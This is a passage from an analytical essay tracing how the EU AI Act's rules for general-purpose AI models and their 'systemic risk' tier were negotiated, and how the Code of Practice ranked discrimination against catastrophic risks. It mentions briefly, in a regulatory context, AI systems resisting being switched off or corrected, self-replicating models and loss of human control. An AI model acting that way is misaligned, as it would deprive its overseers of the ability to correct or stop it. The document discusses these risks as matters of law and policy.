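By then the Czech government held the presidency, and its drafts delayed the duties. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which ministers took up on 6 December, kept the principle that some high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems, but only through an implementing act, a secondary rule that fills in the details of a law. The Commission would have to consult and assess the likely effects in detail before passing one. The Council explained that this procedure would give member states the final say. Until the Commission acted, the company behind the CV tool's language model would not have known what it had to do.

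Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) described this postponement as the goal of a "lobby blitz" by technology companies. The companies did prefer delay to the French text, but the associations had asked for the rules to be removed, and the Council kept them. Governments also had their own reason to postpone, because they wanted control over rules whose effects nobody had studied.

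Slovenia addressed general-purpose AI in a draft a year before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and the member states' ambassadors approved the December text on 18 November, also before the release. This contradicts Boine and Rolnick's account, in which European policymakers noticed the gap after ChatGPT's release and added rules late in the process. The release did make it much harder to leave the matter to a later act.

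### The same demand without catastrophe

In April 2023 the accountability community, acting on its own, called for the regulation of general-purpose AI. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, Alex Hanna and Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and three other researchers published *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (2023). More than 50 people and organisations signed it, and AlgorithmWatch, which had not signed the October letter, published the same demand.

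The AI Now Institute summarised the brief in five points:

1. The law should cover a broad range of general-purpose AI, and not only chatbots and language models.
2. These models carry inherent risks and have already caused harm, which companies cannot effectively prevent at the level of the finished product.
3. Regulators should follow a model from its development onwards, since developers choose the data and the design, and can otherwise profit from distant products without answering for them.
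4. Developers should not be able to shed responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer.
5. The law should not endorse narrow methods of testing that turn into a box-ticking exercise.

The second and third points repeat the central argument of the October letter without appealing to future systems. The fourth point would have ruled out an exemption like the one in the French Article 4c. A legislator who thought loss of control was science fiction could therefore have supported rules for developers for the brief's reasons alone.

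On the fifth point, the brief differed from FLI, which had written that an assessment by an outside body would "guarantee" that a system was accurate, robust and able to withstand cyberattacks. The brief treated evaluation as an unsettled field in which civil society and independent researchers should have a say. A model can pass an accuracy test and still produce insulting text about a minority if the test doesn't check for it. Tests for dangerous capabilities have the same problem, although a test for a specific step in making a weapon has a fairly clear pass mark.

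The brief appeared a few weeks after FLI's widely reported pause letter. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, welcomed it as a call to regulate AI instead of "being distracted by hype", according to Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*. Days later, before Parliament had settled its position, twelve of its members called for rules for powerful general-purpose AI. SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) links their appeal both to warnings that AI might become "dangerously powerful" and to a call by prominent experts for the EU to extend its law.

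### Parliament's article on foundation models

The European Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023. The new Article 28b applied to "foundation models", then a common term for large models that other companies adapt for their own products. Parliament dropped the connection to high-risk uses. The article required every provider of a foundation model to comply before release, including those who released their models under open-source licences, and it had no exemption for small companies or for developers who excluded certain uses.

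Parliament's text would have required providers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and to document the risks they could not remove. Providers would also have had to examine their data for bias, test their models with independent experts, limit energy use, write instructions for companies building on their models, and register each model in an EU database. If their models generated text, images or sound, they would also have had to add safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

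| Draft | What the developer of a general-purpose model had to do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Nothing specific to such models | Duties depended on an intended high-risk purpose |
| Slovenian presidency, November 2021 | Nothing, unless it gave the model a regulated purpose itself | Whoever supplied the purpose became the provider |
| French presidency, May 2022 | Meet most high-risk requirements if a high-risk use was possible | Self-assessment; exemptions for smaller companies and for excluded uses |
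| Council, December 2022 | Meet some high-risk requirements | No direct application before a further act by the Commission |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Reduce foreseeable risks, check data, test, document and register every foundation model | Independent experts involved, but no approval by an outside body |

In the hiring example, all three companies would now have had duties. The model's developer would have had to look for bias before release and give the software firm the information it needed. The software firm would still have been the provider of a high-risk system. The supermarket would have had to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, tell applicants it was using the system and inform them of their right to an explanation. It could not have used the tool if it found no way to reduce the harms it had identified. This came much closer to what EDRi had asked for at the 2022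 hearing than rules for developers alone could have.

The article also required an appropriate level of "corrigibility", safety researchers' term for a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. Resistance to being switched off is the fourth step in the standard argument that people could lose control of AI. Parliament listed corrigibility alongside performance and cybersecurity but did not say what level was appropriate, so a regulator would have had trouble enforcing the requirement. In late 2023, negotiators replaced the article with a different scheme.

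### How much of this was FLI's doing

FLI claimed success early, under the headline "France backs major FLI position" in its *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022). The newsletter noted that FLI had advocated the change since the Commission's first draft. *Science Business* had quoted Tegmark the day after the March hearing, and FLI had held a workshop on general-purpose AI for parliamentary assistants just before the French text appeared. FLI plainly had access, and it was campaigning before the draft moved toward its position.

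The French text matched only part of what FLI had requested. It included Article 15, FLI's first priority, and most of the other high-risk requirements. But France defined general-purpose systems by what the provider intends them to do, while FLI had wanted to define them by what they can do. France also let developers check their own compliance and added two exemptions that FLI had not asked for. Both FLI and France numbered their new articles 4a to 4c, but this is little evidence that France borrowed from FLI, because 4a was the first free number after the Act's general provisions.

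Others were also pressing for this change. In its two 2022 papers, FLI credited the German MEP Axel Voss with an earlier version of its proposal to cover general-purpose systems by default. It also adopted ALLAI's argument that small European companies would otherwise carry the whole burden of making American models comply. Several member states had commented on the Slovenian article, and even before it appeared, some had questioned whether the Act divided duties sensibly between companies. The French presidency said its change struck a fairer balance between developers and the companies that build on their systems, which is close to ALLAI's argument. FLI may have made the reversal more likely or faster, but neither the drafts nor FLI's newsletters show that France would have kept the exemption without FLI's involvement.

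The case for crediting FLI with Parliament's article is even weaker. The article included registration and attention to foreseeable risks, both of which FLI had proposed, but not the outside assessment FLI wanted. ChatGPT, the AI Now brief and FLI's pause letter had all appeared in the meantime, and their effects cannot be separated. The word "corrigibility" does not appear in FLI's 2022 proposals for general-purpose systems.

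FLI's influence on the October letter is much easier to establish. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) reports that FLI published it. The letter takes its definition of general-purpose AI from a paper that FLI's Risto Uuk co-wrote. Its sentence about hundreds of products built on one system is almost identical to one in FLI's May paper, and its four examples of harm are the same as FLI's. Eight rights organisations signed the letter, whose argument was largely written by FLI, a catastrophic-risk organisation, and used evidence of bias and leaked data.

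FLI was open about its wider aim. Jones wrote in May 2022 that the change could reduce current risks and also encourage "a culture of safety as these systems grow increasingly powerful". Rights groups that wanted to reduce current risks could ask for the same rule without sharing FLI's concern about more powerful systems.

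## How the negotiators defined systemic risk

Parliament's article of June 2023 would have put the same duties on the developer of every foundation model. By late October its negotiators were ready to accept two tiers, with modest duties for all such models and heavier ones for the most powerful. The final Act has this structure and uses the term "systemic risk" to separate the tiers. The negotiators worked out the term's definition in about seven weeks, while the governments of the EU's three largest countries tried to keep foundation models out of the law's binding rules.

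### From one tier to two

Spain held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023. On 17 October it suggested a separate category for highly capable foundation models, according to *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025). This undergraduate thesis at Peking University reconstructs the negotiations from drafts, lobbying records and press reports. After the trilogue of 24 October, agreement on two tiers seemed close. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the draft that Spain presented on 5 November would have required all developers to document what their models could do and show that they complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them in an EU database, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits.

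The draft did not settle which models were the most powerful. The Council wanted the Commission to decide within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself because so much depended on them.

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected to the tiers on 23 October. Mangin reports in *BEUC concerned about outcome of potential final round of inter-institutional negotiations* that it feared only generative AI from very large companies would face adequate rules, and that it called the method of sorting systems unclear and complex. This objection is serious in the accountability framing, because a woman denied a job interview by a biased hiring tool is harmed just as much if the model behind it came from a small company. Someone worried about engineered viruses has less reason to object, since a weak model would be little help in making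 one.

### The breakdown of 10 November

On 9 November, in a Council working group, Germany, France and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models. Negotiators were due to discuss these models with Parliament the next day, but Spain no longer had a clear mandate, and Parliament's representatives walked out together (Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023)). Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, later said that when he left the room he would have given the law "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

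The three governments drew much of their power from the size of their populations. A law normally needs a qualified majority, which is at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47% of the population. They needed a fourth state to form a blocking minority, and it could be any of the other 24. On 21 November, Table.Media reported that statutory rules on foundation models were not expected to win a qualified majority.

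France, Germany and Italy had circulated their alternative, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, on 18 November 2023. They said the risk lay "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". They rejected both "un-tested norms" for foundation models and a two-tier scheme, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct.

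The mandatory part was a model card, a data sheet that each developer would have to make available. It would describe the model's abilities and limits and could include its number of parameters, its intended use, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A supervisory authority could help write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct the problem, legislators could design sanctions after an observation period and an impact assessment.

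In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), the political scientist Jascha Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions. Bareis slightly overstated the problem in writing that there would be no external check, since the supervisory body could inspect model cards. But a card can be complete and accurate while describing a badly biased model, and the three governments' plan would have required the developer to disclose the bias but not to correct it.

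Like EDRi and its partners, the governments had started from the premise that a system's danger depends on its use. They concluded that the law should regulate uses and not the model itself. This ignored the non-profits' point from 2022 that a firm building on a model can rarely fix a flaw in it.

### Opponents in Germany and Brussels

Germany's federal and state data protection authorities publicly opposed the government's position. They warned that replacing regulation with self-regulation would create legal uncertainty for citizens and companies, Table.Media reported on 30 November. Two days earlier, a group of AI experts had written to the government that a weakened or failed Act would be "a historic failure". Netzwerk Autorenrechte also expressed great dismay at Germany's new position in its *Offener Brief zur Haltung Deutschlands zur geplanten KI-Grundverordnung*, sent to Chancellor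 Olaf Scholz and two ministers on behalf of 15 authors' and translators' associations with 16,500 members in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

The best-known rights groups were also opposing the government over facial recognition, which the Act's bans were meant to restrict. In the minutes of the Bundestag's digital affairs committee, *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung vom 8. November 2023* (2023), a questioner cites criticism on the subject from almost 30 organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and EDRi.

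German business mostly supported the government, though its interests were mixed. According to Table.Media, the industry federation BDI and its French counterpart MEDEF wrote to the negotiators to oppose two tiers. The digital association Bitkom backed the three governments in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023). The German AI Association (2023) agreed that the Act should concentrate on applications. But many of its more than 400 members build products on other companies' models, and it warned that without proper documentation these firms would face a liability risk they could not manage. It therefore supported a defined list of minimum duties that model developers would owe their customers, which was more than the three governments had offered.

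The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigned on the same side as the data protection authorities. Its *Save the EU AI Act* (2023) accused the three governments of moving "an immense compliance and liability burden" from powerful developers to smaller European businesses. Bareis made almost the same argument from the accountability side. FLI's appeal also invoked safety, European innovation and a poll in which more than 80% of respondents supported regulation, but it did not mention extinction.

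### The compromise

On 19 November, the Commission proposed a compromise draft that dropped the term "foundation model" and distinguished general-purpose AI models from the systems that companies build on them. It adopted the model cards from the three governments' paper and added voluntary codes of practice. But it kept the two tiers that the governments had rejected, with extra duties for models that posed a systemic risk. Regulators would at first identify these models by the computing power used to train them.

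The final trilogue began on 6 December, and negotiators had provisional terms for general-purpose AI by early the next morning. The Commission would keep a list of models with systemic risk, and all developers would publish summaries of their training content (IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*). At a Science Media Center (2023) press briefing on 7 December, the law professor Philipp Hacker concluded that the three governments' fundamental opposition to binding rules had apparently failed. The talks continued until 8 December, largely because of disagreement over police use of AI.

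| | Parliament, June 2023 | Germany, France and Italy, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers | One | One | Two |
| Legal force | Binding duties | Codes of conduct with compulsory model cards | Binding duties, with a voluntary code for showing compliance |
| Duty to reduce risks | Every foundation model | None in law | Models with systemic risk |
| Bias | Examine the data for bias | Report the results of bias studies | Document methods of detecting bias; reduce it if it is a systemic risk |
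| Sanctions | Fines | None at first | Fines |

### What the definition requires

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The definition applies however the developer sells or distributes the model, but it excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. Gstrein and colleagues note that the text no longer distinguishes foundation models from generative AI, which matches what FLI had recommended during the trilogue.

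Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as models improve.

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", meaning through the firms that build on the model and the organisations that use their products.

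Suppose a very capable language model makes hundreds of hiring tools less likely to recommend women. The effect concerns a fundamental right, spreads from one developer to many employers, and could well have a significant impact on the market. But because the definition uses the word "specific", a developer can argue that it excludes discrimination, which is a risk of software in general. Much weaker models discriminate too, as did the Dutch tax authorities' risk model, which wasn't a general-purpose model. This argument would be harder to make about detailed help with a biological weapon, if only the most capable models can give it.

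The definition can also be read more broadly, to include discrimination. A capable model may discriminate in ways that a weak one can't, for example by inferring an applicant's ethnicity or illness from innocent details in a letter. Its abilities may also lead many firms to adopt it, which makes its errors more harmful than the same errors in a little-used model. Recital 110 supports this reading, because it lists "harmful bias and discrimination" among the risks that deserve attention and says that systemic risks grow with both capabilities and reach. But a recital explains a law's articles and cannot override them. The dispute became practical when the experts drafting the Code of Practice had to decide which risks every provider must examine.

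The rest of Recital 110 draws on both framings. Its first examples are major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then lists risks that "international approaches" have identified, including lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That last phrase also appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the British AI summit on 1 November 2023. Most of the other listed risks, including bias and discrimination, closely follow a code of conduct that the G7 had published two days earlier.

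| Part of the Act | Elements closer to accountability | Elements closer to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(65) | Fundamental rights; reach | High-impact capabilities; public security |
| Article 53 | Information for firms that build on the model; public summary of training content | None |
| Article 55 | Reports of serious incidents, which can include breaches of fundamental rights law | Adversarial testing; protection of the model against theft |
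| Annex XIII | Numbers of business and individual users | Computing power; autonomy; access to tools |
| Recital 110 | Discrimination; privacy; disinformation | Weapons; self-replication; loss of control |

The assignment of measures to the two accounts of harm is approximate. A person concerned about discrimination may also want adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and an incident report can also concern a disaster.

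### The duties in each tier

Article 53 applies to general-purpose models in both tiers. The developer must keep technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The documentation covers energy use and, where applicable, how the developer looked for bias in the data.

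In the hiring example, the software firm would learn more about the language model than under the Commission's original proposal. But Article 53 doesn't require the developer of a lower-tier model to reduce any bias it finds, a duty Parliament had wanted. The developer also doesn't have to give the software firm the documentation if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights and other key information. This exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

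Article 55 adds four duties for the upper tier. Developers must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack

The strongest of these duties is to reduce risks, and its scope depends on how systemic risk is defined. If discrimination counts as a systemic risk, the developer of a powerful model must look for it and act to reduce it. If it doesn't, that developer has little more to do about bias than the developer of a weaker model, and most of the responsibility falls on the software firm and the supermarket.

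### The same term in the Digital Services Act

The EU had already used the term "systemic risk" in the Digital Services Act (DSA), its 2022 law on online platforms. The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must assess the spread of illegal content and any negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public security, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being. The DSA lists non-discrimination among those rights, and it doesn't require the risk to come from an advanced capability.

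The DSA's systemic-risk rules depend on how many people a service reaches, while the AI Act's depend mainly on what a model can do. A video app with 50 million users and a simple recommendation algorithm falls under the DSA's rules but has no general-purpose model for the AI Act's rules to cover. A powerful new language model with a thousand users could fall under the AI Act's rules but not the DSA's. If a large platform builds such a model into its service, the AI Act's recitals presume that the platform's DSA risk assessment is enough, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

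The DSA also requires an independent audit at least once a year. Spain's draft of 5 November included audits for the most powerful models, but the final AI Act has no equivalent duty.

A 2023 report by Maham and Küspert, which Gstrein and colleagues summarise, used "systemic risks" differently again, to cover social disruption, ideological uniformity and the concentration of power in a few AI companies. These harms could be serious even if no model helped anyone build a weapon, but the AI Act's definition covers them only if they are specific to high-impact capabilities.

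### Where 10²⁵ operations falls

Under Article 51, a model belongs in the upper tier if technical tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (roughly, individual additions and multiplications) to train the model. The developer can try to rebut the presumption.

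The threshold is a total number of operations, but Wang mistakes it for a speed, in operations per second. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would take about 29 days to reach the threshold.

For a standard language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

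Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 3.8 × 10²⁵, almost four times the threshold. Meta published figures of about this size for two of its Llama 3 models in 2024. The smaller model would also exceed the threshold if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens.

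Parameter count alone can mislead about how much computation a model needs, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion per token needs about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, less than half as many as the model with 70 billion.

According to Wang, negotiators first considered a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and lowered it to 10²⁵ in the final trilogue. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had used the higher number to decide which models' developers had to report to the US government. Wang argues that the change deepened the compromise with industry, because the new threshold still excluded nearly every model except GPT-4. But it covered more models than 10²⁶ would have, including the example with 405 billion parameters.

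Training compute does not measure how many people later depend on a model. Annex XIII partly corrects this by including the number of users among its criteria, and it presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access. Even then, a model below the compute threshold stays in the lower tier until the Commission designates it.

The formula also has no term for what the training data contains. Two companies could train models of the same size on the same number of tokens, one using carefully balanced examples and the other using text full of racist stereotypes. Both models would get the same score. Bitkom argued more generally that a model's size does not measure its risk, and many rights campaigners would agree. The campaigners would conclude that smaller models need rules too, while Bitkom wanted the law to focus on uses.

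By late 2026, the threshold had become a poor measure of capability. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, a threshold set just below the compute of 2023's best model is less than a sixtieth of the best model's compute three years later. The presumption then covers models that are no longer among the most advanced. It can also miss efficient models, and models that do better by computing for longer before they answer, because the Act counts compute used to refine a model before release but not compute used to run it. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but it does not appear to have done so.

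### Why the negotiators chose this text

In a thesis on why the EU moved from strict rules for all foundation models to a much weaker scheme, Wang attributes the change mainly to two young companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Wang uses process tracing, which means reconstructing a sequence of events and checking whether the evidence at each step fits a proposed cause. Wang considers three reasons why small companies might have succeeded where Google and Microsoft had failed.

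The first is privileged access. Aleph Alpha met members of the German government twelve times between June and November 2023, and its founder attended a cabinet meeting in August. Cédric O, a Mistral adviser and shareholder, had been France's digital minister. He had supported stronger AI rules in office, but by October he was warning that the Act could kill Mistral. Wang finds much less evidence that American companies lobbied national governments.

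Wang rejects the second explanation, that the start-ups had a different message or strategy, because both they and the American companies argued that strict rules would harm European competitiveness. The third explanation is that governments trusted the start-ups more because they were European. Wang finds some support for this in ministers' statements, but admits that the evidence is indirect and that gaps in the public record weaken the causal argument.

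This explains the three governments' change of position in November well, but it explains the two tiers less well. Spain had proposed the tiers in October, before the three governments changed position, and those governments then opposed them. Microsoft had also suggested on 13 October that legislators use a compute threshold to single out the most advanced models. By then most of the large American companies no longer opposed all rules for such models and were arguing about where the line should be.

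The final text was closer to the start-ups' position than to their governments' paper. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had said in November that regulators should look only at the most powerful models, and the text requires risk reduction only for those. But Mensch had also opposed mandatory disclosure of training data, and Article 53 requires a public summary of it. The companies gained lighter rules for less powerful models but did not avoid binding rules altogether.

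ChatGPT probably did more to bring those rules about than to shape their content, because after its release the Council could no longer easily postpone the details. The schedule also put pressure on negotiators to agree. Spain's presidency ended in December and Parliament faced elections in June 2024, so a failed trilogue could have delayed the whole Act or even prevented it from passing.

Both communities helped to defend binding duties in November, when Germany, France and Italy might have removed them. Their separate effects are hard to identify because FLI, the German authorities and many others were making similar demands at the same time. The catastrophic-risk community's ideas are easiest to see in Recital 110, although much of its wording came from texts that governments had already agreed. The three governments had cited the G7 process as a model for self-regulation, but its list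 of dangers ended up in a law with binding duties. The accountability community's concerns appear in the same list and in Article 3(65), which mentions fundamental rights but covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.

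## How the Code of Practice ranked the risks

The AI Act left open whether discrimination by a powerful model is a systemic risk. The Code of Practice's drafters had to decide, because the Code tells providers of the most capable models which risks to examine before release. The first two drafts listed large-scale discrimination as a risk that every such provider must assess. The drafters took it off this compulsory list in March 2025 and did not put it back in the final text of July 2025.

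### Who wrote the Code

Nearly 1,000 stakeholders joined the process, according to the European Commission's *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. They could speak at working group meetings and comment in writing. The opening statement of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions before drafting began, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

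Independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and required them to have no financial interest in the outcome. One of the four working groups dealt with transparency and copyright, which concern all general-purpose models. The other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. Together they produced the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired those three groups, with six vice-chairs.

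*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, describes their backgrounds. Samwald is an Austrian professor who works on testing AI models, and Schaake is a Stanford fellow in technology policy. The vice-chairs included a co-founder of Britain's AI Security Institute and one of its early staff members. Most of the nine were therefore closer to the catastrophic-risk community than to the rights groups. This doesn't fully explain the later change in how the Code treated discrimination, because the same nine had signed the second draft, which listed it.

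Industry made up only about 20% of the participants, according to Laura Caroli in CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2025). Caroli sorted the civil society participants into longtermists worried about existential risk, rights and consumer organisations, and copyright holders. Companies had influence beyond their numbers because nobody could make them sign, and Caroli warned that a code written against industry's wishes would have no legitimacy. Model providers also met the chairs in separate workshops, though the European Commission promised in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) to share the minutes with everyone. Companies could not simply block the Code, because the AI Office could set the rules itself if the Code was not ready by August 2025.

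### The lists, draft by draft

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Listed | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
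| Automated AI research | Listed separately | Part of loss of oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Harmful manipulation | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Compulsory | Optional | Provider must consider it but may then drop it |
| Privacy violations | Not among the six main types | Provider must consider them | Optional | Provider must consider them but may then drop them |

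The first column follows the summary in DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*. The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, complained that even the first draft's list favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over risks to fundamental rights for which there was already evidence (CDT, 2024).

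The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, dated December 2024, included among its examples of discrimination the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions and a model that passes illegal discriminatory patterns on to many products built on it. This is almost exactly the hiring example. The drafters said they had chosen the risks by considering whether each was specific to high-impact capabilities, whether major international frameworks recognised it, and whether a model's developer could assess it.

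In March 2025 the drafters moved discrimination to an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration". Providers would have to examine discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it as a systemic risk and it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had taken part in three working groups, protested on its website that the draft had downgraded fundamental rights to "optional". The Tech Policy Press article *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* called the list of optional risks "shockingly broad", since it also included major accidents, threats to democratic processes and child sexual abuse material.

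The change was smaller for privacy violations, major accidents and child sexual abuse material, which were already outside the compulsory list in December. Signatories had promised to consider these risks, and under the new draft they would do so "as appropriate". Discrimination was the only risk that the new draft removed entirely from the compulsory list.

### Whether a systemic risk must come from advanced capabilities

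The drafters' main reason was legal. They said they had focused the list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, as the Act's definition requires. The definition had not changed since December, so they must have begun to apply it more strictly.

The legislators who had negotiated the Act objected within weeks. On 25 March, Parliament's negotiators and a representative of the Spanish Council presidency wrote to the Commission's vice-president, Henna Virkkunen. Sixteen organisations and individuals then sent her a second letter, *Civil society's urgent warning*. They included CDT Europe, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and, from the catastrophic-risk community, The Future Society. The second letter summarises the legislators' view that the risks posed by a model in the upper tier are significant because of its reach or its foreseeable effects, and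 need no further narrowing.

Both letters rely on how models enter the upper tier. The Commission can place a model there because of its impact, including its number of users, even if it is not among the most capable. Suppose the Commission did this to a mediocre model that half of Europe's employers used. If only risks from frontier capabilities counted, the provider might have no systemic risks to assess, and moving the model up would have had little point. This is a good argument that lawmakers had more than capabilities in mind.

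The letter doesn't remove the word "specific" from Article 3(65), which its signatories had accepted during the negotiations. A court would start from the wording and give limited weight to a letter that some of the negotiators wrote fifteen months after the deal. The governments that had fought hardest for lighter rules had not signed it.

But a strict reading that excludes discrimination because weaker models also discriminate would exclude cyber offence too, since criminals were already using ordinary models in their attacks. The drafters seem to have used a looser reading for cyber offence, which they describe as "significantly lowering the barriers" for attackers or increasing their potential impact. Both are matters of degree. The drafters would need a reason not to apply the same reading to discrimination.

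One possible reason is that bias doesn't generally get worse as models improve, whereas their hacking ability increases. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputes this with research on dialect. As models grew larger, they understood African-American English better but could also become more prejudiced against people who used it. This is the most useful evidence in the dispute because it links a rights risk to the quality that puts a model in the upper tier. However, it concerns only one kind of prejudice and can't show that bias in hiring follows the same pattern.

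The critics also appealed to international practice. The joint letter quotes the first International AI Safety Report, which counted biased outputs and privacy violations among the harms of general-purpose AI that are "already well established". Bengio led both that report and one of the Code's working groups. The report and the Code are consistent, since a harm can be well established without being specific to the most capable models. But the Act requires the drafters to take international approaches into account, and Recital 110 mentions bias among the risks those approaches have identified.

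My reading of the Act would be that it permits either list. 

### Whether other laws and other firms can deal with it

The drafters accepted that the risks they had removed were serious, but thought other laws would address them better. They named the AI Act's own rules for AI systems, the GDPR, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest platforms. CDT reviewed these laws and found gaps in each.

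The AI Act's high-risk rules cover the CV-sorting tool, so the software firm that sells it must manage the tool's risks, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the design of its own system or by giving users information. CDT concludes that this duty would not cover a risk that comes from the underlying model. That is slightly too strong, since the firm could at least delete names from CVs before the model reads them. But the model might still infer an applicant's sex from a career break or a women's football team, and the firm can't retrain it. The separate duty to assess effects on fundamental rights applies to public authorities and certain private services, which would probably not include a supermarket.

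Other products are not classed as high-risk. If a careers chatbot advised women to ask for lower salaries than men, its provider might only have to tell users that they were talking to a machine.

The remaining laws help less. Regulators decide case by case whether the GDPR applies to a model. The DSA requires only the largest platforms and search engines to assess effects on rights. The Digital Markets Act applies to companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and doesn't require them to assess such effects.

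The drafters' argument has also weakened since they made it, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules for hiring, the main alternative to the Code.

According to the joint letter, the drafters also reasoned that risks to rights arise more clearly in finished products and that the firms building those products should handle them. Those firms would then have to deal with bias that comes from the model itself. Suppose 300 hiring tools use the same model, which recommends 30% of men for interview but only 27% of equally qualified women. If each tool screens 1,000 women a year, 9,000 fewer women are recommended each year than if the model recommended them at the same rate as men.

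An employer with 100 applicants of each sex would expect 30 men and 27 women to be recommended. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size, because the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points. Even a software firm with 1,000 applicants of each sex could not be confident that anything was wrong. It would need about 1,800 of each before a three-point gap reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

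The developer could find the problem much more easily by giving the model thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. The software firms could run the same test, but they would be repeating one another's work. The drafters are right that such a test would be incomplete, because the size of the gap depends partly on how each firm words its instructions to the model and whether a human reads the rejected applications. That is a reason for both the developer and the software firms to test. CDT points out that the developer didn't even have to tell the software firm what it had done to detect bias.

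### Making the Code easy to sign

According to the joint letter, the drafters also said they wanted to make compliance as easy as possible by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that all but one of the frameworks the drafters cited failed to address human rights and child sexual abuse material in any meaningful way. Meta's and Google's frameworks did not mention bias or discrimination.

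The companies had designed those frameworks for catastrophic risks, so a code modelled on them would naturally rank the risks the same way. This was convenient for the companies, and the letter says the chairs were "under huge pressure" to attract signatures. Such pressure is plausible for a voluntary code, but the letter gives no evidence that any company asked for discrimination to be removed from the list.

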